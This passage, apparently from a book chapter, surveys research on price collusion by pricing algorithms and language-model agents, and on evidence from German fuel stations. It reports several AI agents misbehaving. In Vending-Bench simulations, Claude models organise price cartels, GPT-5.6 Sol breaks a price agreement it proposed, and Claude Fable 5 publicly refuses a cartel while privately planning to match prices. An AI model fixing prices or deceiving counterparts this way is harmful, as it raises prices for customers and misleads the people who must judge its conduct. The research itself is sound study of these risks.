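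It is also harder to accuse a shop of scheming when its agent is overlooking an easy way to earn more. But the mistake leaves both shops earning more than they would at the competitive price. Chica and colleagues point out that when sellers outsource their pricing, a supplier that serves several competitors chooses how much the agents explore and how fast they learn. A supplier that limited exploration to keep prices high would be much more blameworthy than one that did so to save sellers the cost of experiments.

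### What happens after a price cut

In a real market, the most informative observation is how rivals respond when one seller cuts its price for a reason that doesn't affect the rivals' costs or demand. Dorner's distinction between costly punishment and ordinary competition helps interpret that response. Suppose shop A cuts its price from $5.50 to $4.40 and keeps it there for a second day.

| B's price on the second day | A's profit that day | B's profit that day | What it suggests |
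|---|---|---|---|
| $5.50 | $22.78 | $15.30 | B's agent hasn't learned to respond |
| $4.10 | $18.02 | $19.22 | Ordinary competition, or a mild punishment |
| $3.00 | $14.28 | $16.80 | A punishment that costs B money |

If B stays at $5.50 and A keeps its extra profit, the earlier high prices were probably apparent collusion. If B drops to $3, both prices later return to $5.50, and A ends up worse off than if it had never cut its price, genuine collusion is much more likely. A response of $4.10 is ambiguous because it is also B's most profitable price that day. In such cases, Dorner suggests looking for sellers that pass up obviously profitable price cuts, but agents that don't know a cut would be profitable also pass it up.

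The timing of an agent's response to a price cut helps rule out spontaneous coupling. An agent with memory can respond the day after a one-day cut, while a memoryless agent reacts only as its own falling profits change its table. Seeing cuts by different sellers would also help, since an agent may punish one rival and ignore another.

If no seller ever cuts its price, sales records can't show whether a cut would be punished. Chica and colleagues describe tables that would set the competitive price forever after any cut, and others that would set the high price whatever happened. Until a seller cuts its price, both kinds produce the same high price every day, and only inspecting the tables would reveal the difference.

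## Collusion by language-model agents

Language-model agents avoid the long training that makes Q-learning impractical for most businesses. A language model has already learned from text about shops, price wars and cartels, so a seller can describe the business in a few paragraphs and let the agent set prices the same day. But a language model has no table of estimates for a researcher to inspect. The closest substitute is the text it writes before setting a price, which may not reflect how it chose that price.

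In most experiments, the agents can see one another's prices but can't communicate in any other way. In some simulated businesses, they can also send emails. An agent that emails a rival to propose a minimum price is fixing prices in the ordinary sense, but an agent that just keeps its own price high may not be.

### Two prompts and 300 rounds

Fish and colleagues tested two of their agents, which write notes to themselves between rounds, competing in the logit market that Calvano and colleagues had used. Each run lasted 300 rounds. The researchers did not tell either agent whether its rival was a person or a program. They multiplied all money amounts by 1, 3.2 or 10 in different runs, in case the model was biased toward certain price levels.

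Every agent received the same instruction to maximise long-run profit, followed by one of two endings:

- The first told the agent to explore different strategies but that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability".
- The second encouraged riskier experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold".

Neither prompt mentioned collusion, retaliation or price wars. The researchers ran each one 21 times with GPT-4 and measured the last 50 rounds.

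Both prompts led to prices above the competitive level of 1.47. With the second prompt, the average price was 1.69, about halfway to the monopoly price of 1.92, and the profit gain index was about 55 per cent. The first prompt led to substantially higher prices, some above the monopoly price, and to total profits close to those of a monopolist. The second prompt's remark about lower prices gave the model no new information, since agents with the first prompt consistently answered yes when the researchers asked whether undercutting sells more.

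The first prompt is better for a pair of sellers if both use it, but not for a seller whose rival uses the second. When Fish and colleagues had an agent with the first prompt compete against an agent with the second, both still charged more than the competitive price, but the agent with the second prompt charged less than its rival and earned more. A seller choosing a prompt therefore faces much the same temptation as an umbrella shop choosing a price.

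### Planting a sentence in the agent's notes

Of the 88,419 sentences in the agents' notes, 239 mentioned a price war, and 221 of those were about avoiding one. About 60 per cent of the 221 came from agents with the first prompt. However, the reasons a model gives in its notes may not be the ones that determined its prices.

To test whether the notes affected prices, the researchers returned to rounds 2 to 13 of the 42 finished runs. They replaced one agent's plans with one of three sentences about avoiding price wars, erased its other notes and let it set a price. Repeating this for each sentence, run and round, and for both agents, gave 3,024 observations. Prices were 0.039 higher on average than in the original runs. Fish and colleagues put this increase at about 5 per cent of the monopoly markup, the gap between the monopoly price and the cost.

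The content of the planted sentence affects the price, and erasing the other notes is unlikely to explain the change by itself. When the researchers planted sentences about undercutting instead and erased the same notes, prices fell by 0.038 across 4,032 observations.

The price-war sentences also raised prices more for agents with the second prompt (by 0.058) than for agents with the first (by 0.020). Fish and colleagues take this as a sign that the first prompt already inclines the model to avoid price wars, even when its notes don't mention them. That is plausible, but the effects are small and come from the first few rounds. Concern about price wars is probably one cause of the high prices, but these tests don't rule out others.

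### How strongly the agents respond to a price cut

Fish and colleagues also estimated how an agent's price depends on both sellers' prices in the previous round, using rounds 101 to 300.

| Change in the agent's price for each 1.00 change in | First prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Its own previous price | 0.484 | 0.280 |
| Its rival's previous price | 0.103 | 0.022 |

With the first prompt, a rival's price cut of 0.10 lowers the agent's price by about 0.01 in the next round. Roughly half of that reduction carries over to the following round, so the response fades gradually. Fish and colleagues find this pattern consistent with a reward-punishment scheme that is steeper with the first prompt.

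This is weak evidence of punishment. If the rival kept its price 0.10 lower permanently, the agent's own price would eventually fall by about 0.02. A seller in this market that cared only about the current round's profit would cut its price by about 0.04, so the agents respond less than ordinary competitors would. Dorner's test is for a response that costs the punisher money. The estimate also averages over price changes the agents chose themselves, most of which may have been small. Forcing an agent to make a large cut, as Calvano and colleagues did, would be a better test.

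When a model writes down its pricing rule in advance, researchers can read its response to a price cut directly instead of inferring it from the price history. *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (2026), which is mainly about how people design pricing rules, also had language models choose a complete rule at the start of each of five repeated games. Most chose something like tit-for-tat, which starts with a high price and then copies the rival's last move. The tendency was strongest in models that reason at length before answering. One of these, GLM-5, reached the highest prices of any participant, human or machine.

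### Do smarter models compete harder?

The GPT-4 runs date from December 2023 and January 2024. In February 2026 Fish and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2, at a high reasoning setting and with only the first prompt. The average price was 1.79 and the profit gain index was about 43 per cent, with a median of 60 per cent. That is less than GPT-4 achieved with the same prompt, but still well above the competitive level. Both models have since been superseded, GPT-5.2 by several releases. A follow-up by the same group found the tendency to price above the competitive level, to varying degrees, in models from the Claude and Gemini families.

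The consultancy Keystone reports a different result. In its two-seller test, OpenAI's o3-mini reached the competitive price within 500 to 700 rounds, while the less capable GPT-4o took longer and sometimes had not reached it after 3,000. Keystone suggests that smarter models adjust faster and so are less likely to keep prices high. The GPT-5.2 results count against this idea, because GPT-5.2 is a much stronger model than o3-mini, but its runs stopped at 300 rounds and prices might have fallen later. Even if Keystone is right, customers could pay too much for a long time, since 500 rounds is more than a year of daily pricing.

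### Sellers that differ in patience or data

Keppo and colleagues argue that the high prices depend on the sellers being alike. They used the same logit market, with agents running on a version of DeepSeek-R1, an open model that reasons before answering. This version has 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model). They ran each arrangement ten times, and each run ended when the sellers' prices had stayed within 5 per cent of each other for 100 rounds, or after 1,000 rounds.

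| Sellers | Average price | Above the two-seller competitive price |
|---|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 1.80 | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 1.62 | 10% |
| Only one sees the rival's past prices | 1.58 | 7% |
| One large model, one smaller model | 1.78 | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 1.51 | 3% |

Keppo and colleagues set each agent's patience through a discount factor in its prompt. The factor was 0.95 for patient agents and zero for short-sighted ones, so only the current round's profit counted for the latter. Two short-sighted agents ended at the competitive price. When a short-sighted agent was paired with a patient one, the short-sighted agent kept pricing just below its partner, and the threat of lower prices in later rounds gave it no reason to stop. In a typical run, the patient agent settled at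 about 1.65 and the short-sighted one at about 1.60.

Vaguer instructions may not have this effect. In a version of their second prompt, Fish and colleagues told the agents that earlier profit is always preferable to later profit. The average price barely moved, from 1.69 to 1.68. The agents' notes mentioned price wars 1.7 times as often, perhaps because the instruction drew attention to the future. But preferring early profit is far milder than ignoring the future completely, so the two results don't really conflict.

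The data result follows from a small change to the patience condition. Suppose shop B notices a price cut by shop A only with probability ρ (rho). With *C*, *D* and *N* again standing for the collusive, deviation and competitive profits, A has no reason to cut its price if

δ ≥ (*D* − *C*) / [(*D* − *C*) + ρ(*C* − *N*)].

If B always notices a price cut, the threshold for the umbrella shops is 0.53, as before. It rises to 0.69 if B notices half of the cuts, and to 0.92 if B notices one in ten. So the shop with better data has more reason to cheat, because its rival is less likely to catch it.

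Something similar happened in the run that Keppo and colleagues describe in detail. The agent that couldn't see its rival's prices settled on 1.60. The other agent, which could see its rival's prices, first raised its own price to see whether the rival would follow. When the rival didn't, it tested lower prices and settled at 1.55, taking some of the rival's customers. The agent without price data could still have noticed that its sales were falling, but it stayed at 1.60.

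### More sellers, and sellers of different sizes

Textbook theory predicts that collusion gets harder with more sellers, and Keppo and colleagues conclude that this also holds for language models. Three agents took slightly longer than two to settle, four took 542 rounds on average, and five did not settle within 1,000. The agents also gave more defensive written reasons, referring more often to being undercut.

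The percentages for three or more sellers are misleading, however, because they compare every market with the competitive price for two sellers, and the competitive price falls as more sellers enter. The same demand formula gives competitive prices of about 1.37 for three sellers, 1.33 for four and 1.31 for five. The agents charged about 46, 23 and 15 per cent more than these prices. The five-seller markets never settled, so the 1.51 is an average of the lowest price on offer in the last round, and most of those sellers charged at least that much. Adding sellers weakened collusion, but prices stayed above the competitive level even with five.

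With three sellers, the agents' prices rose to, or extremely close to, 2.00, the monopoly price for a market with three products. A single owner of all three products loses fewer customers when it raises all their prices, because buyers can't avoid the increase by switching to the third product.

Pairing the 32-billion-parameter model with a 14-billion-parameter version hardly lowered prices, although the two took 458 rounds to settle instead of 195. The larger model kept its price fairly steady at around 1.82 while the smaller one tried different prices, then gradually began to follow it. Once the smaller model had settled into a range of 1.80 to 1.85, the larger one moved down to 1.75 and took more of the sales. A difference in ability can therefore help two agents find a common price, because it gives one of them a stable price to follow.

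Keppo and colleagues repeated the main comparisons with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, five runs each. Two patient agents charged 2.31 on average, 57 per cent above the competitive price. Unequal patience lowered this to 2.00 and unequal data to 2.09. Differences between the sellers reduced prices, as before, but all three averages are above the monopoly price of 1.92. Two sellers that both charge 2.31 would earn only slightly more than competing sellers, because so many customers would stop buying. At 2.00 they would earn almost as much as a monopolist. For GPT-5-mini, then, making the sellers different helped customers but probably helped the sellers too. Prices under unequal patience were still 36 per cent above the competitive level, so "fragile" seems too strong a word for this collusion.

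### Four different models in one market

Real sellers are likely to buy software built on different companies' models. Lee (2026), in *Who Leads and Who Collects*, tested such a mix with four sellers and four cheap models: Google's gemini-3.1-flash-lite, Anthropic's claude-haiku-4-5, OpenAI's gpt-5-nano and DeepSeek's deepseek-flash. All were set to use as little reasoning as their suppliers allow. Lee used a shortened form of the first prompt from Fish and colleagues and ran every combination 20 times, with 200 rounds per run. The competitive price for four sellers is 1.33 and the monopoly price is 2.05.

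| Sellers | Average price | Profit gain index |
|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 79% |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 72% |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 24% |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −15% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 92% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 73% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 33% |
| One of each | 1.41 | 2% |

Results depended heavily on the model. Four Claude agents usually agreed on a single price within 10 to 15 rounds, much faster than the four agents in the Keppo experiment. The GPT agents earned less than competing sellers would, but their customers didn't benefit, because in 14 of the 20 runs prices drifted up to between 2.80 and 3.20, where few people buy. A regulator who looked only at profits would mistake this for competition. In four of the Gemini runs, the agents got stuck at their opening price of 3.00 and described the situation as a stable cooperative equilibrium,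 although they earned less than half the competitive profit.

Mixing models didn't lower collusion in general. The collusion index averaged 31 per cent in mixed markets and 40 per cent in uniform ones, a gap that chance could easily explain. Pairs that included Gemini tended to collude less than the average of the two models' uniform markets, though Gemini with GPT gave inconsistent results. Pairs with Claude but not Gemini tended to collude more. None of the differences for individual pairs is statistically significant after Lee corrects for the number of comparisons. The best evidence that diversity helps customers comes from the market with one of each model, where the index was far below the uniform average in both batches of runs.

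Lee's explanation is that the models differ in the price they start at and in when, if ever, they stop adjusting it. Every Gemini agent opened at 3.00 and every Claude agent at 2.50. Prices then fell for about 30 rounds, after which both models almost stopped changing them, so a market that started higher tended to stay higher. The GPT agents never stopped adjusting their prices. Only 11 of the 100 runs with GPT agents reached stable prices, compared with 102 of the 120 runs without them.

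After round 30, when a rival undercut a Gemini agent, the agent lowered its own price in the next round only 22 per cent of the time. For Claude agents, the figure was 18 per cent. This looks more like apparent than genuine collusion, because a rival could often undercut without retaliation. DeepSeek's agents did this in markets with Gemini agents, charging 1.79 on average while Gemini's charged 1.85, and they kept a larger share of the profit. In the two-model markets, DeepSeek earned more than Claude, Claude more than Gemini, and all three more than GPT.

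The seller whose agent pushed prices up therefore gained less than the seller whose agent followed. In the Keppo experiment the leader gained more, because the larger model set the price level and then undercut its follower. Both experiments show that different models can keep prices high together, and a third supports this. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), whom Lee cites, had sellers choose quantities instead of prices. Pairs of models from different companies colluded about as much as identical pairs.

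Lee tested the cheapest version of each model and allowed it hardly any reasoning, and the ranking could change with the next release. The ranking is therefore not enough to conclude that Google's models collude and OpenAI's don't.

### Two sellers that use the same model

In these experiments, agents running the same model were separate and learned only from their own market. Fish and colleagues made sure their queries didn't become training data for later models. *LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) is a theoretical study of what happens when both sellers ask the same model for prices and its supplier retrains it on the results.

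Suppose the model recommends either $4 or $5.50 to each umbrella shop, each half the time. If both shops always get the same recommendation, $5.50 earns $20.25 and $4 earns $18, so retraining favours the high price. If the two recommendations are unrelated, $5.50 earns only $16.88 on average, because the other shop often undercuts it, while $4 earns $20.25, so retraining favours the low price. The two prices earn the same on average when the recommendations match 80 per cent of the time.

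The two main parameters in Cao and Hu's model are the language model's leaning towards high prices, which changes with retraining, and output fidelity, which is how closely its recommendations follow that leaning. Below a critical level of fidelity, prices always end up competitive. Above it, prices can settle at either a competitive or a collusive level, depending on the language model's initial leaning. With perfect fidelity, the sellers end up fully colluding unless the language model starts with no leaning towards high prices.

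Sellers have good reason to want high fidelity, because they want software that gives consistent answers. Retraining less often can also make collusion more likely, because each round then uses more data and a chance run of low prices is less likely to tip the model back towards competition. This only applies if the model already leans far enough towards high prices. Even then, it occasionally recommends a low price, which Cao and Hu say gives the sellers plausible deniability.

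The paper's later title, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture*, is more cautious and avoids the word "collusion". The mechanism requires a supplier that learns which recommendations made money for its customers. That seems more likely for a specialist pricing company than for the maker of a general chatbot, which may never see a shop's profits. So far, the mechanism has been shown only in theory.

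### Agents that can write to each other

Vending-Bench, a test by Andon Labs, gives a language model $500 and a simulated year to run a vending-machine business. The score is the money left at the end. In a version called the Arena, several models run machines at the same location and can email, trade with and pay one another. According to TechFeed, a Japanese technology site, the agents in the July 2026 round knew their rivals were AI systems but not which models they were, because they had human pseudonyms.

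In February 2026, Futurism described the first widely reported cartel, which involved Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to the website Claude World, Opus persuaded its three rivals, including Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water. It also sold stock to GPT-5.2 at markups of 22 to 75 per cent when that agent ran short. The site also says Opus seemed to understand that it was in a game, which makes it harder to say what the model would do with a real shop.

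Price collusion fell and then rose in later Claude models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Opus 4.8 still joined price cartels, but less often than its predecessors, and that it made less money than they did. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* found that Claude Fable 5 was the only model to initiate price collusion when it competed against Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. In other business simulations, Fable 5 formed cartels in 9 of 12 runs, compared with 4 of 12 for Opus 4.8.

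An agent can win without joining a cartel, though. GPT-5.5 had earlier beaten Claude Opus 4.7 in the Arena without ethical compromises, according to Blockchain News' *GPT 5.5 beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs Vending Bench Arena*.

The July 2026 round pitted GPT-5.6 Sol against Claude Opus 5 and Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. All three bought drinks for $1.50 a bottle. Sol proposed that nobody sell below $2.15, and the others agreed. Reece (2026), summarising a TechCrunch report, writes that Sol immediately cut its price to $2.14. Sol finished first with about $7,400, ahead of Opus 5 with about $7,000 and Kimi K3 with about $3,200.

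Messages make it much easier to arrive at a high price, because one agent can name it, but they don't remove the incentive to undercut. Sol might win customers from both rivals by giving up one cent of margin.

Some reports of this round confuse two tests. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that Opus 5 finished the competition with a balance of $11,182. TechFeed attributes that figure to the test in which each model runs its business alone, so it doesn't measure earnings from collusion.

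TechFeed also contrasts the episode with Anthropic's assessment, published days earlier, that Opus 5 had the lowest rate of deceptive behaviour among its recent models. Both accounts could be true, since the lowest rate need not be zero and a developer's tests may not include a rival who offers to fix prices. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) rightly cautions that a simulation doesn't prove the model would behave this way in a live business. The simulation's scoring also counts only money, a narrower goal than most shop owners have.

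Reading an agent's emails may not be enough to tell whether it is colluding. NeuronFeed's *Claude Fable 5 shows increased deception and price fixing* describes an exchange in which a rival invited Fable 5 to join a cartel. Fable 5 replied that "I can't and won't enter into any agreement to fix prices", while privately planning to match its competitors' prices. Ordinary competitors also match prices, so neither the email nor the prices would show whether the refusal was sincere.

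## Collusion between agents that can tell customers apart

Personalized prices can help customers when sellers compete, but agents that learn to set prices on their own might not compete. *Artificial Intelligence, Data and Competition* (Xu, Zhang and Zhao, 2024; last revised August 2026) simulates agents that see customer data and face a rival.

### A market with labelled customers

Two sellers offer identical products that cost nothing to supply. Customers arrive one at a time, and each seller uses its own data to assign the customer a label. Each seller then sets a price, and the customer buys from the cheaper one if she is willing to pay that price. If the prices are equal, the seller is chosen at random.

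Each customer's willingness to pay is a whole number from 5 to 20, with all values equally likely. A seller with 16 labels knows exactly what each customer would pay. A seller with four labels knows only whether that amount is 5 to 8, 9 to 12, 13 to 16 or 17 to 20, and a seller with one label knows nothing about the individual customer.

Fully rational sellers who competed only once would make no profit here, whatever data they had, because each would undercut the other until the price reached cost. Any substantial profit is therefore a sign of prices above the competitive level.

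Each seller uses a Q-learning agent whose table has a row for every label and 200 prices in each row. The agents keep no record of past prices, so they can't respond to a price cut as the agents of Calvano and colleagues did. Xu and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of data. Prices settled after about five million customers on average.

### Two shops, two groups

Suppose shops A and B sell identical phone cases that cost them nothing. Half the customers are students and half are tourists, and each customer would pay up to $10 for one.

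| | Price for students | Price for tourists |
|---|---|---|
| Shop A | $6 | $8 |
| Shop B | $8 | $6 |

A sells to every student and B to every tourist, so each earns $3 per arriving customer on average. A could charge tourists $5 and earn $5 from each of them instead of nothing. Why doesn't its agent do this?

The Q-learning formula adds the profit from this customer to 95 per cent of the highest entry for the next one, who may have the other label. When A quotes a tourist $8 and sells nothing, the next customer has an even chance of being a student, and the student row contains high entries. Profit from students therefore raises the entries in the tourist row. A's entry for charging students $6 settles at about $63, and its entry for charging tourists $8 settles at about $57, even though A never sells anything at that price.

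If the agent last tried charging tourists $5 during a price war, when its prospects looked poor, the entry for $5 might be stuck at $40. The agent would have to try $5 about ten times before that price looked better than $8. With a separate agent for tourists, nothing would leak, and the entry for $8 would fall towards zero until another price had a higher entry.

This is apparent collusion, since each agent fails to make a profitable price cut and neither could retaliate the next day. Even with a single label, the agents earned 74 per cent of monopoly profit, whereas the memoryless agents of Calvano and colleagues priced close to the competitive level. The single-label result looks more like the spontaneous coupling that Banchio and Mantegazza described, in which price wars end when both agents jump back to a high price. Xu and colleagues mention companion work in which such cycles eventually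 disappear, leaving prices at the competitive level.

### Who gets which customers

To isolate the effect of labels, the researchers first made all customers identical, so the labels carried no information about them. The agents still used the labels to divide the market. One agent charged strictly less than the other in 93 per cent of segments with two labels, and in 86 per cent with 16. Dividing segments only requires one agent to price above the other, whereas sharing a segment at a high price requires both to choose exactly the same price out of 200.

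Prices were high in only some of these segments. With two labels, 46 per cent of segments had a single cheapest seller and a price of at least half the customer's willingness to pay, compared with only 12 per cent with 16 labels.

When there were at least four labels and they did reveal willingness to pay, high prices were most likely in the segments with the highest willingness to pay. A high price in those segments brings in more profit, which carries over into the other rows and helps keep the entries high for whatever prices the agents charge in the other segments, including low ones. High prices for some customers therefore tended to occur alongside low prices for others.

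More labels also meant less collusion overall. Xu and colleagues compared four set-ups to find out why.

| Set-up | Share of monopoly profit above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| One agent per seller, one label | 74% |
| A separate agent for each of 16 known values | 61% |
| One agent per seller, 16 informative labels | 26% |
| One agent per seller, 16 meaningless labels, identical customers | 25% |

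Knowing what customers would pay accounts for about a quarter of the fall from 74 to 26 per cent. The rest comes from having many labels in one table, where high profits in a few segments are enough to keep prices low in the others.

Xu and colleagues suggest that a regulator could assign different labels to similar customers, which would weaken collusion without revealing anything about the customers. The idea is ingenious, but it depends on agents treating every label as a separate situation. Software that could detect that the labels were meaningless could merge them.

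### Firms that meet in several markets

Economists had a theory of this kind of collusion long before pricing agents. In *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, Bernheim and Whinston (1990) worked out when firms that compete in several markets can sustain more cooperation than firms that compete in only one.

Suppose shops A and B are the only ones in one town, and a second town has A, B and C. In each town, high prices would bring in a total profit of $100 a day, competition would reduce that to zero, and a dollar tomorrow is worth 65 cents today. If the three shops in the second town split the profit equally, each gets about $33 a day, and all those daily payments together are worth about $95 today. Each shop would rather undercut the others and take nearly $100 at once.

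If A and B accept $32.50 a day each in the second town, C gets $35, just enough to keep it from undercutting. A also earns $50 a day in the first town, for a total of $82.50. That daily income is worth about $236, more than the $200 A could gain by undercutting in both towns. The arrangement holds because a price cut in one town would start a price war in both.

Firms can also divide territories outright. *Collusion at the Extensive Margin* (Byford and Gans, 2014) extends the theory to firms that stay out of each other's markets for fear of counter-entry. It cites Rural Press, an Australian newspaper publisher, which objected when a rival started selling in one of its towns and warned that it might expand in return. The rival withdrew, and the courts fined both companies. *Does Multimarket Contact Facilitate Tacit Collusion?* (Ciliberto) finds that US airlines that overlap in more markets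 have more similar and more rigid prices.

In the classical theory, an extra market never makes collusion harder, and high profits in one market help keep prices high in the others. Xu and colleagues found the opposite on both points. Their agents cannot threaten each other, so they cannot use an extra segment to strengthen a threat.

Collusion still fell as labels were added when the agents had a one-round memory, so memory didn't restore the classical pattern. Collusion was also much lower than without memory. But memory makes the table far larger. With four labels, each entry would get fewer than three random tries on average, compared with about 100 in the main experiment with 16 labels. The test is therefore weak evidence about well-trained agents.

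Language models, which can read the market's history, may behave more like the firms in the theory. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (Lin, Ojha and colleagues, 2024) had pairs of identical models decide how much of each of two products to supply over 50 rounds. In a representative run with GPT-4.1, each seller became the only supplier of one product, and consumer surplus was 27 per cent below the competitive benchmark. Neither seller returned to the product it had dropped, although doing so would have been profitable at first.

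Some of this specialisation could be innocent, because each seller had lower costs for one of the products. But the models also divided the market when the costs were nearly equal, at 49 and 50. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) used the same kind of market with six pairings of models and found severe collusion in half of the runs that had no special safeguards. In both experiments the models divided up products rather than customers.

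### When one seller has better data

Xu and colleagues also gave one seller 16 labels and its rival only one, so the rival had to charge everybody the same price.

| | Seller with 16 labels | Seller with one label |
|---|---|---|
| Average profit per customer | 2.10 | 2.24 |
| Price in segments it wins, as a share of willingness to pay | 34% | 48% |
| Price in segments it loses, as a share of willingness to pay | 68% | 70% |
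| Most it could gain at once by changing its prices | 4.24 | 0.47 |

The better-informed agent lost some customers, mostly those willing to pay a lot, by quoting them more than its rival did. It won the rest by charging far less than it needed to. The rival therefore had little reason to cut its single price, since a small cut would reduce its margin on the lucrative customers it already had and win few new ones.

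Xu and colleagues call this a "Bait-and-Restraint-Exploit" strategy and describe the better-informed agent as teaching the other to collude, though they stress that it doesn't understand why the pattern works. The word "strategy" may still overstate what the agent has learned. It passes up price changes that would triple its profit until the rival reacted. Xu and colleagues argue that undercutting would eventually provoke a price war, but an agent that had failed to find better prices would behave in much the same way. The pattern persisted when they varied the learning rate and discount factor, but they tested memory and an alternative algorithm only on sellers with equal data.

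Either way, the seller with better data didn't earn a higher profit. The seller with one price kept the most valuable customers, while the seller that could identify customers sold to the rest at low prices.

### Choosing how much to know

A firm that understood this might limit the data it gives its agent. The average profits per customer show what it would choose.

| Labels used by sellers 1 and 2 | Seller 1's profit | Seller 2's profit | Joint profit |
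|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 2.56 | 2.56 | 5.12 |
| 2 and 2 | 2.89 | 2.89 | 5.78 |
| 4 and 1 | 3.23 | 3.40 | 6.63 |
| 4 and 4 | 2.57 | 2.57 | 5.14 |
| 16 and 16 | 1.68 | 1.68 | 3.36 |

When one seller uses four labels and the other uses one, neither can earn more by changing only its own number of labels. No other combination tested has this property. This combination also produces the highest joint profit and the lowest consumer surplus of all those tested.

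Finer labels generally raise consumer surplus in this market because they weaken collusion and let sellers serve people who would refuse a single high price. So the sellers' own choices lead to the worst result for customers, without coordination. Xu and colleagues warn that privacy rules restricting customer data could have a similar effect.

That would be an important objection to such rules if real markets worked this way, but the simulation can't show that they do. Its two sellers have identical products and no costs, and its customers never hide their data. To find the best number of labels by experiment, a firm would have to let prices settle under each option, which takes millions of customers every time. Xu and colleagues think firms probably use surveillance pricing to compete directly with each other, but acknowledge that there is no explicit evidence of it.

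### A platform, its sellers and a biased shopping agent

Separate businesses can learn to exploit more than customer data. *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (Affonso, 2026) simulates an online platform, six sellers and a shopping agent that chooses one product for the customer. The platform learns whether to rank products by quality or by sellers' bids for a good position, and which products to give a badge. The sellers learn how much to bid and how heavily to tailor their descriptions to AI. "Vertical" means that the platform and the sellers operate at different levels of the market and aren't rivals.

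The shopping agent is a formula, not a live language model. Affonso based its biases on measurements of earlier models, such as a test in which Claude Sonnet 4 chose from the top half of a product list 77 per cent of the time. Another formula sets the sellers' prices, so customers lose by getting worse products for their money, not by paying more for the same product.

| Who learns | Change in consumer surplus |
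|---|---|
| Platform only | −27.0% |
| Sellers only | +9.6% |
| Both | −37.1% |

If the separate effects added up, consumer surplus would fall by 17.4 per cent. It falls by more than twice that because tailored descriptions work best near the top of the list, and the platform decides which products go there. If the platform ranks by quality, the descriptions mostly promote good products. The ranking is a likelier reason for this than the one Affonso gives, that better sellers can afford more tailoring, because the model's profit formula includes no cost for tailoring. When Affonso made the ranking depend entirely on bids, the sellers' learning cut consumer surplus by 69 per cent.

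Neither side needs to punish the other, because neither gains by holding back. This is closer to exploiting a weakness, though in the customer's software rather than in the customer, and it isn't collusion by Harrington's definition. When Affonso substituted an agent that judged only quality and price, the extra loss from joint learning fell from 19.7 percentage points to 0.7.

The size of the harm depends heavily on how little weight the biased agent gives to quality and price. In Affonso's figures, the best product scores only about 0.05 points higher than the worst on quality and price combined, while first place in the list adds 1.30. Tripling the weight on quality reduced the extra loss to 10.6 percentage points. No real platform or shopper took part, and newer shopping agents may be less biased.

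Fixed prices also rule out coordination on lower prices, which could help customers. *Algorithmic Collusion of Pricing and Advertising on E-commerce Platforms* (2025) simulates agents that set both prices and advertising bids. When customers' search costs were high, the agents could learn to coordinate on lower bids and lower prices. Data from Amazon fit this result, since prices were lower in markets that combined high search costs with heavy use of pricing algorithms.

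## Evidence from real markets: fuel stations and rented housing

Suppose the only two petrol stations in a small town install pricing software, and a year later both charge four cents a litre more. Oil may have become more expensive, so margins are better evidence than prices. If margins rose too, the cause may be a new motorway junction that brought extra drivers, and only a comparison with similar towns whose stations installed no software can rule that out. The software may also have raised margins without collusion, by forecasting demand better than the owners did, but then it should raise them just as much for a station with no rivals. Evidence of collusion has to include some sign of the mechanism, such as a change in how each station responds when the other cuts its price.

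Economists have gone furthest towards collecting all of this in two markets, German petrol stations and American rented apartments.

### Looking for software in the prices

Since August 2013, German petrol stations have had to report their price changes to a government database within a minute. Drivers can see the prices on websites, phone apps and satnavs. The authorities hoped this would increase competition, but the database also gives pricing agents a live record of every rival's price.

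Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, used this database to study what happened as pricing software spread. The working paper (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2021) describes the method at length and covers 16,027 stations from January 2016 to December 2018. Clark and Ershov (2023), two of the four authors, later summarised the final results.

There is no public record of which stations used the software, and the suppliers don't disclose their customers, so the researchers looked for stations whose pricing habits changed suddenly. The working paper tracked how many times a day a station changed its price, how large the changes were, and how quickly it reacted to a rival. For each habit, a statistical test identified the week with the sharpest change. A single habit might change for other reasons, so the researchers counted a station as an adopter only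 if at least two habits changed within four weeks of each other. The final version dropped the size of price changes and added how strongly a station's prices responded to the price of crude oil and to local weather.

About a fifth of stations qualified as adopters. In the working paper, over half of the shifts in pricing patterns came in the spring and summer of 2017, and a German trade magazine reported that such software had become available that summer. Among stations where the number of daily price changes shifted, the average rose from six to nine. The software's makers advertise its speed, but where reaction times shifted, the average fell only from 64 minutes to 54.

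### Stations that choose to adopt

Stations that adopted pricing software tended to be in denser areas and to face more competition. When Assad and colleagues adjusted only for the differences they could measure, they found that adoption had almost no effect on margins. But unmeasured differences could hide an effect, for instance if owners buy software when a price war is about to start and the price war lowers margins by as much as the software raises them.

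To address this, the researchers used an instrument, a variable that influences whether a station adopts but doesn't otherwise affect its margins. They chose the share of the same brand's other stations that had already adopted. Head offices often pay for training and part of the equipment, so a station may adopt because of a head office decision, regardless of local conditions. When the share of adopters in the rest of the brand rose by ten percentage points, a station's own chance of adopting rose by about 6.5 points. The researchers then estimated the effect on margins using only the part of adoption that the brand's share predicts.

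The brand instrument is valid only if the brand changed nothing else at the same time. A head office that took over pricing from its station managers in the summer of 2017 could have produced much the same pattern, with or without the software. In one check, the adoption share of an unrelated brand had no effect, as expected. Another check used local broadband quality as the instrument, because most of this software runs online, and gave similar, somewhat larger estimates. However, the broadband data were too coarse to compare two stations in the same postcode, so the paper's most important result depends on the brand instrument alone.

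### One adopter or two

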